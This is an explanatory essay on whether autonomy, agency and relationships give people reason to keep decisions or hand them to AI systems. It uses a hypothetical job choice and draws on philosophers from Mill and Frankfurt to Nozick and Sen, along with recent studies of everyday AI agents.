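# Autonomy, agency and relationships as reasons to keep or hand over decisions to machines

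## What is at stake when a machine could choose better?

People care how their lives turn out, and many also care who makes the decisions along the way. Philosophers disagree about whether deciding for oneself matters in itself. It may only be a sensible rule of thumb, because people usually know their own circumstances best and so their lives tend to go better when they decide for themselves. Software that predicts how a choice will turn out makes that rule less reliable, because sometimes the prediction will be better than the person's own.

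In a hypothetical example with invented figures, Lena has three job offers and prefers one of them. An AI system with records of many people who share her skills, tastes and circumstances picks a different one. People like Lena who take the job she prefers report an average life satisfaction of 7.0 out of 10, while those who take the system's pick report 7.6.

In real life, that gap would need careful checking. The people who took the other job may have been happier to begin with, and many of them could still score 5 even though the average is 7.6. But suppose the job itself causes the difference and nothing else known about Lena would shrink it. Then she can expect to gain 0.6 points by taking the system's pick. It would be normal for her to care about such figures. *Uncomfortable Decisions*, a book chapter, points out that people deciding whether to have a child want to know whether children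 make parents happy, and that cancer patients want survival rates.

### Four levels of support

The system could help Lena in four ways, which leave her with different amounts to do.

| Level | What the system does | What Lena does | If Lena does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Shows her pay, hours, staff turnover and how satisfied earlier recruits are | Weighs the facts and picks a job | She has no job |
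| Recommendation | Names one job as the best for her | Takes the advice or leaves it, then answers the employers | She has no job |
| Default | Prepares an acceptance that goes out on Friday unless she stops it | Stops it or lets it go | She has the system's pick |
| Acceptance | Accepts a job on her behalf | Finds out where she will be working | She has the system's pick |

The big step is from recommendation to default, because the machine's choice then takes effect unless someone intervenes. But a system's stated level of delegation can be misleading. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that under pressure, or with many cases to get through, a human supervisor can end up approving whatever the machine proposes, because it has already supplied the framing and the alternatives as well as the default. This probably isn't a risk for Lena, who has three offers and a week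 to think, but it may be for a recruiter with three hundred applications a day.

The same paper warns that, even at the mildest level, language models' outputs reflect preferences about what counts as a good outcome that users did not choose. Ranking jobs by reported life satisfaction is a judgement about what makes a job good, and somebody other than Lena made it. But AI advice can also bring expertise to people who cannot afford a professional and show them options they would have missed. The paper proposes comparing each use with what would happen without it. For Lena, that is the choice she would make unaided, which has a score of 7.0.

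AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks for a user, have made the acceptance level a practical matter. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example. A chat assistant asked to fix a bug returns a correction for the user to inspect, whereas an agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and commits the result under the user's credentials, with few points at which the user could step in. The paper studies OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. People have since begun using agents for everyday errands too. Megan Roszak, a business founder and mother of twins, has an agent that returns her online purchases and got her $250 back on items she once would not have bothered to return, CBS News reported in *How people are using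 AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (November 2026). Other users do part of the task themselves. Guillaud (2026), in *Qui pilote les agents ?*, recounts how the reporter Emma Roth had Meta's agent Muse find clothes on Amazon in her size and colours, then removed the ones she did not want and approved the order. Most European consumers are not ready to let AI do more than advise them where their money is concerned, according to Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*.

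People who hand over whole tasks still seem to care about the conditions under which the machine does them. Ma and colleagues used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by the value at stake in each and by whether the user's experience had met it. Relative to how often users mentioned each part of the agent, values came up disproportionately often in connection with what a run cost, what the agent could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask the user. Users' experience met their values 67.7% of the time where posts described how well the agent did the task, but only 10.7% of the time where posts described exposure to risk. These percentages are a poor guide to users in general, because Reddit users who write about an open-source agent are unusual and people tend to post when something has gone wrong, but they do come from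 people who had already chosen to delegate.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, explain that AI agents are appealing because a person can set the end goal and some constraints and let the system work out the means. This suits errands. A passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and has no wish to specify every turn. A job is different because, if Lena's end goal is a satisfying life, the job is the means, and she will spend forty hours a week doing it.

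### Welfare, and whether anything else counts

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes *for that person*, which is distinct from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it makes the giver better off.

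Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, so a Benthamite would add up how Lena's days feel, at work and outside it.

Desire theorists hold that Lena's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The simplest version counts only present desires, which may be rash wishes formed in anger. A more careful version gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, but it has trouble with people who do not know their options. The encyclopedia's example is a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery because he has no conception of either life, though he might well have been better off outside. Many desire theorists therefore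 ask what a person would want if fully informed. This makes the system's data relevant, since Lena has never done any of the three jobs.

According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for Lena even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Critics call this elitist. A common response is to adopt a hybrid theory, on which these things benefit her only when they bring her pleasure or satisfy a desire.

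Life satisfaction, the measure used in Lena's case, does not exactly match any of the three. It is an answer to a survey question, and someone can rate her life an 8 out of pride while dreading most mornings. One could easily object, then, that the system measured the wrong thing. To focus on the harder question, suppose that the results of the system's pick would be better for Lena according to hedonism, desire theory and a list theory whose list does not include how she came by the job.

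Welfarism is the view that only welfare has value in itself, so everything else, including Lena's choosing for herself, matters only through its effect on welfare. It is weaker than utilitarianism, which adds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. A welfarist may instead give priority to the worst off. The view's main attraction is that its defenders can ask who is better off if Lena keeps the choice and ends up at 7.0, and nobody else gains. A critic who answers that no one is, but that it was still worth it, has to explain why.

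Welfarists can value choice as a means to well-being, much as people value medicine as a means to health, and there is decent evidence that choice does improve well-being. Retirees and unemployed people both lack jobs, yet their well-being differs strikingly. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) proposes that a major reason is agency and choice, since unemployment is involuntary by definition and retirement is often voluntary. People who retired against their will are more like the unemployed in this respect, which fits the explanation. A welfarist can accept all of this, because findings that people do better when they choose cannot show that choice also matters for its own sake.

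Researchers who study technology often leave unclear whether autonomy and agency are good in themselves or only for their benefits. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction. In 90 of them, autonomy and agency were valued for their benefits to the user, and in 57 their value was implicit or unclear. Only 21 treated them as good in themselves, and several of those did so by calling them basic psychological needs. That phrase is ambiguous, since a need may just be something people cannot do well without.

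A non-welfarist value is something that matters in itself, beyond any contribution it makes to anyone's welfare. The non-welfarist values that bear on Lena's case mostly concern how a result comes about. On a process-based account, how it came about is part of what is valuable. Suppose four women in Lena's position all end up in the job the system picked, one through each level of support. All four report 7.6, a number that already reflects any pride or resentment about how they got there, and they are equally well off by whichever theory of welfare is correct. A welfarist would consider the four cases equally good, unless the route made a difference to someone else. A process-based account allows that the woman who weighed the facts and picked the job has something valuable that the woman who learned of it afterwards lacks.

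How much that something is worth is a separate question. A person could believe in it and still think it worth only a tenth of a point, in which case Lena should take the system's pick, however she arrives at it. Much of the public argument skips this question. *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, a Cosmos Institute essay on deferring to AI, argues that a good life is a practice of self-authorship, in which hard decisions and mistakes are part of how a person develops. On that ground it rejects the opposing case, which it presents in its strong form: people are bad at satisfying their own preferences and report more satisfaction when algorithms help, so preferring autonomy to better results is a bias, "a fetishization of process over results". The essay may be right about self-authorship, but that does not yet give Lena a reason to forgo 0.6 points over this job, because she could take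 the system's advice about employment and still shape much of the rest of her life herself.

### Autonomy, agency and relationality

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competence, which includes the capacities for rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops a person from acting on their desires or whether they have the means to do so.

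Agency is bringing things about by one's own action in pursuit of one's own aims. It comes in degrees. Chai and Railton divide it into capacities such as having goals, planning and learning from unexpected results. On their account, even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency.

A smoker who hates his habit but crosses town at midnight for cigarettes shows agency without much autonomy, because he plans and acts effectively on a desire he would rather not have. Someone can also have autonomy without much agency. Suppose Lena thinks it over, decides that she cares far more about her life outside work than about which firm employs her, and tells the system to accept whichever job it ranks first. She has autonomy at least in making this arrangement, because it follows from her own values, but she does very little to get the job.

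Relationality covers the ways in which a person's decisions, and their value, depend on relationships with other people. It can be missing even when autonomy and agency are present. If Lena weighs the offers by her own standards, negotiates the salary herself and signs for a job in another city without telling the partner who will have to move with her, she exercises both autonomy and agency. But she hasn't made the decision together with someone whose life it also changes.

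In a relationship, it can also matter why someone made a choice. The philosopher Ken Boyd imagines an algorithm that advises someone to date the person who makes them laugh and likes them for who they are. The advice is sound, but the partner would still hope that algorithms had nothing to do with the choice. Other people can also help make a decision possible. *Towards a shared and supported decision-making model*, a paper on end-of-life care, notes that many seriously ill patients struggle to express their preferences, or to hold on to them, without support. Leaving such a patient to decide alone would respect her independence but might do little for her autonomy.

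Other writers distinguish these words less clearly. Bennett and colleagues found that papers on human-computer interaction often use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, for anything from the feeling of having caused an event on a screen to living by one's values. A reported gain in "autonomy" may therefore be a stronger feeling of control over a button. When engineers call an AI agent autonomous, they mean that it runs without supervision, which has no bearing on whether its user governs their own life.

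The label "non-welfarist" is also contested. Some philosophers, including James Griffin and Connie Rosati, count autonomy as part of welfare, as one of the things that make a life go well for the person living it, though this is disputed. On their view, the comparison between 7.0 and 7.6 is an incomplete account of Lena's welfare because it leaves out her autonomy. A non-welfarist can accept the figures as a full account of her welfare and reply that other things matter too. Both sides could still give Lena the same advice about the job.

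## What makes a decision a person's own?

Nobody chooses their values from scratch. Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers all affect what a person comes to want, so Lena's choice of job can be her own even if things outside her influenced it. Philosophers disagree about which influences are compatible with governing one's own life, and their accounts differ over how much of the decision she could leave to a machine.

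### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, based his account on the fact that people have desires about their desires. They can observe their own minds and, as Frankfurt (2005) later put it, approve or disapprove of what they notice. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as accept a job. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be without, some first-order desire. Someone's will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition, and Frankfurt thought that only beings with such volitions are persons. A creature without them, which he called a wanton, may reason cleverly about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

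Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts who have equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving but always fails to resist it, so he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict follows whichever desire is strongest and has no preference about which one that is. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He couldn't have resisted, but Frankfurt held that he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on.

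Frankfurt was writing about free will. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Gerald Dworkin used the same structure to define autonomy. On his account, a person is autonomous when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and has come to do so in the right way. He called this second requirement procedural independence. Hypnosis violates it by undermining her ability to reflect on what moves her, whereas good information improves that ability.

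These accounts do not automatically favour choosing unaided. Suppose Lena prefers one job because of its grand title, though she wishes titles didn't move her. She also wants her evenings free, and she fully approves of that desire. If the system picks a job that offers free evenings and she takes it for that reason, the decision is more her own, by Frankfurt's test, than if she had taken the job she first preferred.

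Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), objected that second-order desires have no special authority. A second-order desire is only one more desire, so adding it to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, and moving up to a third order only raises the same problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go on. Frankfurt later admitted that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

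Watson instead distinguished wanting from valuing. A person's values are the principles and ends she would say make up a good life if she were calm and not deceiving herself, and she acts freely when she acts on them. This seems closer to how people decide. Lena is asking which job is most worth taking, and she may never ask which of her desires she would like to act on.

Manipulation is a harder problem, because it can affect a person's values as well as her desires. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a 1988 survey of theories of autonomy, John Christman considers a version of Frankfurt's reply on which an endorsement is decisive if the person believes that no accurate further inquiry would change her mind. But a hypnotist could make someone want something and stand by that desire even after she learns about the hypnosis, and her endorsement would then count as decisive. Similarly, a woman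 raised to see subservience as her calling may both want to serve and approve of wanting to, because the same training produced both attitudes. Christman also discusses an objection from Marilyn Friedman, who doubted that the higher-order desire is always the truer one. If a woman hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it out of a sense of duty that others drilled into her, the hatred may be more her own than the duty.

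Frankfurt partly accepted this consequence. In a footnote he imagines that someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, and he allows that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. That may be right about responsibility, but it is much less convincing as an account of self-government, because another person arranged what the addict would want.

### How the desire came about

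Dworkin's procedural independence was meant to deal with such cases, but it seems to bring back the regress. If the act of identifying with a desire must itself be autonomous, then the person apparently has to identify with that act as well, and so on. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman responded by looking at the desire's history. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. She need not have chosen the desire, because nobody is self-made in that sense. She also does not need a further desire to approve of it, which helps to stop the regress.

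*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a case that shows why it matters how a person came to want something. An employer keeps promoting similarly qualified colleagues over a highly skilled worker so that it can go on using the worker's talents directly. The worker comes to feel that the management jobs weren't attractive anyway. By Frankfurt's test, the desire to stay in the same job is the worker's own if the worker wholeheartedly endorses it. It probably isn't by Christman's test, since most people would object if they saw that they had come to want something in that way.

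The same question applies to preferences that a machine helps to form. Suppose Lena has used a job recommender for years and has gradually acquired a taste for the kind of firm that pays to appear in it. She might endorse the taste and still be angry to learn where it came from. (Whether advice really changes people's values is an empirical matter for later.)

Christman's test also has a weakness, because people judge their histories by standards that those histories gave them. The woman whose family raised her to serve may look back on her upbringing and approve. His later, more demanding account, as Rubel and colleagues summarise it, requires that she would not feel alienated from her values after sustained reflection, over time and in a range of conditions, on how she came to hold them. Feeling alienated from a value means finding it incompatible with one's sense of who one is. Fewer indoctrinated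 people would pass this test, but some presumably still could if their conditioning were thorough enough. Some philosophers conclude that no purely psychological test is enough and that a person's relationships and social standing also matter.

### Choosing a plan of life

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), focused on whole lives more than on single desires. He described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She shapes it through successive decisions, but luck and other people shape it too. Raz set three conditions for autonomy: the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that others do not coerce or manipulate her.

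He explained the need for options with two imaginary people. A man has fallen into a pit with enough food to keep him alive, and he can only ever decide whether to eat or sleep now or a little later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so she can think only of escape. Either of them might endorse every desire they act on, but neither has much control over the course of their life, because his choices are all trivial and hers all concern survival.

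More than a century earlier, John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should choose their own plans of life because choosing exercises their faculties. Someone who lets the world choose for him needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation, whereas someone who chooses for himself has to observe, gather materials, foresee consequences, decide, and have the self-control to stick to his decision. Mill conceded that a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without any of this, but he asked what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being". He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers, and he thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for them.

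Mill called it absurd to live as if nobody had ever found anything out, and he treated custom as evidence of what experience has taught. But he gave three reasons against simply following it. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. The lesson may be sound in general but not suit a particular person. And even a custom that suits her does nothing to develop her judgment if she follows it merely because it is the custom.

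Lena's system largely answers the first two worries, since it draws on many careers and picks out people who resemble her. Better prediction can't answer the last worry, but that worry is a weak objection to handing over a single decision. On Mill's view, the more of their conduct people decide for themselves, the more they exercise their faculties, so a woman who decides most things may lose little by leaving one to a machine. Lena could also study the system's reasons and be persuaded by them, which takes judgment and is not imitation.

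### Three reasons for wanting a choice

Diners usually do well to order for themselves, because what they pick is a good guide to what they will enjoy. In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, T. M. Scanlon called this the predictive or instrumental value of choice. It depends on the chooser's condition, since someone who is drunk or eager to impress may order badly. It also depends on the alternative to choosing for oneself. When Scanlon goes to an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may get a meal more to his taste if one of them orders.

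Scanlon also valued choices for what they show about the person choosing, which he called their demonstrative value. He wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, though she would like the result better if she picked it, because the present means more when it shows his feelings, his memory of what she likes and the trouble he took. For the same reason, he wanted to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better. He felt more strongly still about choosing his career and where to work.

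Choice can also have symbolic value. If people normally make a certain decision themselves unless they are incompetent, not having that choice marks a person as incompetent. Scanlon might therefore insist on ordering his own dinner, even if he gets a worse meal, rather than publicly admit how little he knows about food.

If a machine predicts what a person cares about more accurately than she does, the predictive reason no longer supports choosing for herself. For Lena, that reason now favours the system by 0.6 points. The demonstrative reason still applies, because it never depended on her being the better predictor. Scanlon, for example, knew that his wife would choose a better present. A job Lena picks reflects her own taste and judgment more than the same job would if the system had picked it.

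People disagree sharply, even in small matters, about how much the demonstrative value of a choice is worth. Scanlon noted that some drivers regard pressure to wear a seat belt as a serious loss of choice, though he thought the loss trivial. Demonstrative value can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, Scanlon might prefer that the outcome not depend on him, so that nobody could read it as a judgment of their merits or a sign of his loyalty.

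Accuracy affects the symbolic reason less directly. If Lena's parents insist that she use the system while her brothers choose for themselves, they insult her, however good its predictions are. If nearly everyone came to use such systems for choosing jobs, using one would not reflect on her competence. Scanlon made a similar point about laws that restrict people for their own good, which are easier to justify where the tendency to choose badly is so widespread that the law treats no particular group as inferior. So the symbolic reason could fade as machines improve, but only through changes in habits and expectations.

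### The four levels of support

None of these accounts gives much reason to object when the system only gives Lena information, and several count in its favour. Facts about hours and staff turnover help her reflect, as Dworkin would want, and might lead her to ask where her preference for a grand title came from, which is the sort of question Christman's test relies on. Raz's conditions would still rule out a display that hid one of her three offers or misled her about it. Mill's discussion of an unsafe bridge suggests why it may be right to do no more than inform her if she hasn't asked for more. Mill thought that others may seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is only possible, they should warn him and let him go on, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing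 is worth the risk. Lena's case is closer to the second, since her job figures are averages and her preferred job carries at worst a risk of a less satisfying life.

If a user takes a recommendation on trust, it raises Mill's worry about imitation. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* raises a related concern about systems that simulate judgment by producing ready-made answers. The user still chooses, but she practises selecting from the answers she is given and no longer works the problem out. Following the advice passes Frankfurt's test if she endorses her reason for following it. Dworkin and Raz would also want to know how the system persuades her. Mill saw considerable force in the argument that people should choose as freely as possible from the influence of persuaders with a stake in the result. He was thinking of the keepers of gambling-houses, but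 a recommender that takes commission from employers also has such a stake.

With a default, Lena's silence is poor evidence that she made a decision. She may have thought about the system's pick and decided to let the acceptance go out on Friday. Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman could all regard that as her own decision, and it may also show something of her judgment. Or she may have had a bad week and forgotten, in which case no desire of hers, endorsed or not, led to her having the job. The employer and anyone who later checks the system's records would see the same message in both cases.

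At the acceptance level the system decides, so choosing this job loses most of its demonstrative value. An endorsement theorist would then ask whether Lena's decision to use the system in this way was her own. Raz could count that decision as one of the successive decisions by which she shapes her life. Scanlon observed that people value "having the choice whether to have the choice", and Lena would be exercising that choice by using the system. But she might do so carelessly, or give away more than she realises.

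### When delegating is one's own act

People can govern themselves by giving up a choice. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, but the goddess Circe has warned him that their song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes, and they untie him once the ship is out of earshot. In Frankfurt's essay, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't want to take it. He may arrange beforehand to make taking it impossible.

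A contract to sell oneself into slavery also begins with a voluntary choice, but Mill thought the law was right not to enforce one. He argued for leaving people's choices alone because someone's voluntarily choosing a situation, and voluntarily staying in it, is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least bearable. A slave cannot leave, so his staying is not evidence that he finds his situation bearable, and by selling himself he has given up all future use of the liberty that justified letting him choose. Mill concluded that a principle meant to protect freedom cannot entitle anyone to give it up altogether. He recognized that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom, but he doubted that any agreement, except perhaps one about money or money's worth, should leave a person with no liberty to back out.

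Ulysses gave up very little compared with the slave. He could not move his limbs for one stretch of the voyage, while the ship kept to the course he had set. One condition for autonomous delegation is therefore limited *scope*. Lena might let the system accept one of these three offers, provided it meets a minimum salary and doesn't require her to move to another city, without also letting it resign for her two years later.

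She also needs *understanding*. Ulysses knew what he would want when the song began and why he shouldn't have it. By contrast, Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on pages of terms and conditions so that a software update will stop interrupting. The click is voluntary, but it is hardly a decision about anything in the terms. Lena should know that the system ranks jobs by reported life satisfaction, what it leaves out, and what it will do in her name. She doesn't need to know how the algorithm works, just as Ulysses didn't need to know why the song was irresistible.

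*Revocability* is harder to derive, because the ropes were only useful if Ulysses couldn't have them removed on demand. His case supports a narrow exception for a person who binds herself briefly against a change of mind she has foreseen and rejected in advance. His crew could ignore his pleas because he had told them to. Without such an instruction, a system has no comparable reason to ignore Lena if she tells it to stop. On Mill's reasoning, her wish to withdraw is evidence that the arrangement no longer suits her.

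Revoking a system's power to decide can also affect other people. Wilhelm von Humboldt held that contracts for personal services should bind only for a limited period. Mill thought this too simple, because someone who encourages others to build their plans on a promise acquires obligations to them. Before the system answers the employer, Lena can withdraw its power without harming anyone, but afterwards the employer may have turned other candidates away. For a single decision, the right to revoke helps Lena little unless she has a real chance to exercise it before the system acts. If a system makes repeated decisions, such as managing her savings each month, she can stop it in June even though its May decisions stand.

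### Delegating everything

Suppose that Lena is so pleased with the system that she hands over every later decision as well, including where to live and which friends to see. She wants, without reservation, to be moved by whatever it recommends. She has the will she wants, so she seems to pass Frankfurt's test. Frankfurt mentions a similar case in a footnote, where one man admires another so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves the other, without knowing what it is. Dworkin accepted the general consequence that a person could autonomously want to live at someone else's command, even as a slave.

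For many critics this is reason enough to reject the endorsement accounts. One reply is that the accounts may be right about single choices even if they are wrong about whole lives. Rubel and colleagues distinguish local from global autonomy with two examples. Ali runs most of her life as she pleases, but her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for a change. She lacks local autonomy at work but still has global autonomy. Bari lives in an isolated community that expects her to cook, care for her relatives and obey her husband, though she has considerable freedom in how she does so. She has local autonomy but lacks global autonomy. Similarly, Lena's decision to delegate everything could be autonomous even if the life that follows is not.

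Christman notes that Dworkin himself thought of autonomy as a feature of whole lives, so the distinction helps but doesn't refute him. The disagreement is over whether an autonomous life has to include continued deciding. Raz's picture of successive decisions implies that it does. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, say directly that someone who has a developed capacity for self-determination but never exercises it lacks part of her autonomy, even when others fully recognise the capacity.

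A defender of Dworkin could point to a nun who has vowed obedience. Her superiors decide where she lives and what work she does, yet it would be odd to say that her life is not her own. She still holds the faith that the vow serves, and she could come to think that an order betrays it, or leave. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, a conference paper on willing slaves and deferential housewives, proposes examining the conditions of a choice across a person's past, present and future. The nun's vow is her own by that standard partly because she still stands by it. Lena could be like the nun if she kept some aims of her own and checked the system's decisions against them, but then she would not have delegated everything.

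If she kept no such aims, she would also have trouble understanding what she was delegating. She can form a fair idea of what it means to let a system choose among three jobs, but not of what it means to hand over a lifetime of decisions about situations that haven't arisen yet. The wider the mandate, the less she knows about what she is agreeing to. So even if Frankfurt is right that endorsing a desire makes it one's own, Lena's wholehearted approval of the arrangement would be weak evidence that she approves of what it will lead to.

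## What is missing when a good result comes without one's own action?

Suppose Lena carefully delegates her job search to a system. It has a narrow mandate, she understands it and can stop it, and it finds her a good job. The arrangement is her own, but she did little to bring about the result. Robert Nozick's thought experiments about machines help show whether she has any reason to mind.

### Nozick's three machines

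Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks the experiences beforehand, and once inside she believes they are real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and the question of whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind has no answer. They also want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

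Nozick then added machines to supply what the tank lacks. The *transformation machine* turns a person into whatever she would like to be, so she can have courage without having developed it. He thought that people would still not enter the tank after using it. The *result machine* produces in the world any result that the person would have produced. The novel now exists and has readers, but she didn't write it.

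The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *The Experience Machine* combines all three machines in one example. Someone uses the transformation machine to become a talented doctor and the result machine to produce a cure for the common cold. She then enters the experience machine to experience discovering the cure. Her talent and her patients' recovery are real, but she never did the research. Nozick thought the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us".

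The result machine is the closest of the three to delegation because it involves no illusion. If the system accepts a job for Lena, she has a real job with real colleagues, and she knows how she got it. But the result machine produces only what the person would have produced anyway, whereas Lena's system is useful because it picks a job she wouldn't have picked. Lena also still has to do the job. In a 1989 version of the argument, Nozick accepted that a limited stay in the experience machine might be pleasant or even instructive, but objected to spending a whole life there. His worry, like Mill's about following custom, is therefore weaker for a single delegated decision.

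Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism and other theories on which only mental states make a life go well, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains. Even if it refutes those theories, it doesn't refute welfarism, because a welfarist can say that contact with reality and acting for oneself are both good for a person.

### Would people leave the machine?

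Most people refuse to plug in when they first hear of Nozick's experience machine. In surveys that the encyclopedia reports, 84% of Dan Weijers's participants turned down the machine as Nozick described it in 1974, and 71% of Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's turned down a shorter version. But they may simply prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that, because of a mix-up, your entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard wrote three versions and gave each to 24 students, according to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*. Only 13% chose to leave the machine when told that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security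 prison. About half chose to leave when told nothing about their real lives, and about half when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

De Brigard concluded that we should not treat people's reluctance to plug in as evidence that they value being in touch with reality. He maintains this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), pointing to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

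If people cared only about their experiences, however, it is hard to see why half of them would swap a familiar life for an unknown one. Those who stayed may not have been biased either, since leaving could mean losing everyone they knew. Weijers's studies suggest that both points matter. He asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. Support was 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version, but neutralising the status quo explained only 12 of those points. Choosing for someone else explained another 12, and removing irrelevant details explained 16. In a later survey, 42% of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. When the story added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% of a second group of 101 thought so.

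So status quo bias weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't refute it. Many people seem to care about something besides how their lives feel, but part of what they care about is other people, and the original surveys overstated how strongly they prefer reality. We can also learn little about delegation from these surveys, because none included the result machine, where only the person's own action is missing. Hindriks and Douven came closest by testing a pill that improves how life feels while leaving the person in the ordinary world. They found that 53% would accept the pill, compared with 29% for the experience machine. Perhaps people minded the pill less because they would still be acting in the world, but pills are also more familiar.

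Lena could try de Brigard's reversal on herself. Suppose a system had chosen every job she ever had, with good results, and she could now start choosing for herself but would lose 0.6 points by doing so. If she wouldn't accept that loss, some of her present reluctance to delegate is probably habit.

### Aims that cost a person welfare

Lena may also have a reason, unrelated to who chooses, to turn down the system's pick. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* that we should see people in terms of both well-being and agency, and that neither perspective includes the other. A person succeeds as an agent when she achieves her aims, whatever they are, and some of them may do her no good. Someone who wins a fight for a cause at great personal sacrifice succeeds as an agent without a matching gain in well-being.

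Sen distinguished such cases from ordinary kindness. If another person's misery upsets Lena, she may end up better off by relieving it. Sen called this *sympathy*. In a case of *commitment*, she helps even though she will be worse off overall.

Suppose the job Lena prefers is at a firm that makes cheap hearing aids. The hours are long, and she accepts the forecast that she would be less satisfied there than in the job the system picked. She wants it anyway because she cares more about deaf children being able to follow lessons than about 0.6 points of life satisfaction. The system ranked the jobs by life satisfaction, which wasn't her main concern, so she can reject its choice without being mistaken about her welfare. A desire theorist could reply that getting what she wants makes her better off by definition, but then it would be hard to describe anyone as knowingly giving up welfare for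 a cause.

This isn't yet a reason for Lena to do the choosing. She could tell the system about the hearing aids, and it might find a job in which she would help more children. If all she wants is for the children to hear, it doesn't matter who brings that about. It does matter if she wants to be one of the people who helped them. (Sen's view that a full description of an outcome can include the process behind it would make room for this second aim.)

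### Difficulty and struggle

A helicopter passenger can stand on the same summit as someone who climbed Everest, but only the climber has achieved much. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post about her book *Achievement*, Gwen Bradford (2016) argues that an achievement is a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in some product. The product can be worthless in itself, as being on top of a mountain is. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man with one arm. People who struggle towards a goal with no real understanding of what they are doing don't meet the competence condition. Luck can still play a large part in an achievement, as it did in the development of penicillin.

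Bradford uses a form of perfectionism to explain why difficulty can make something valuable, even though people usually avoid it. Perfectionism is the theory that a person's good consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. Reason is the usual example, and Bradford adds the will, which people exercise most when they do something difficult.

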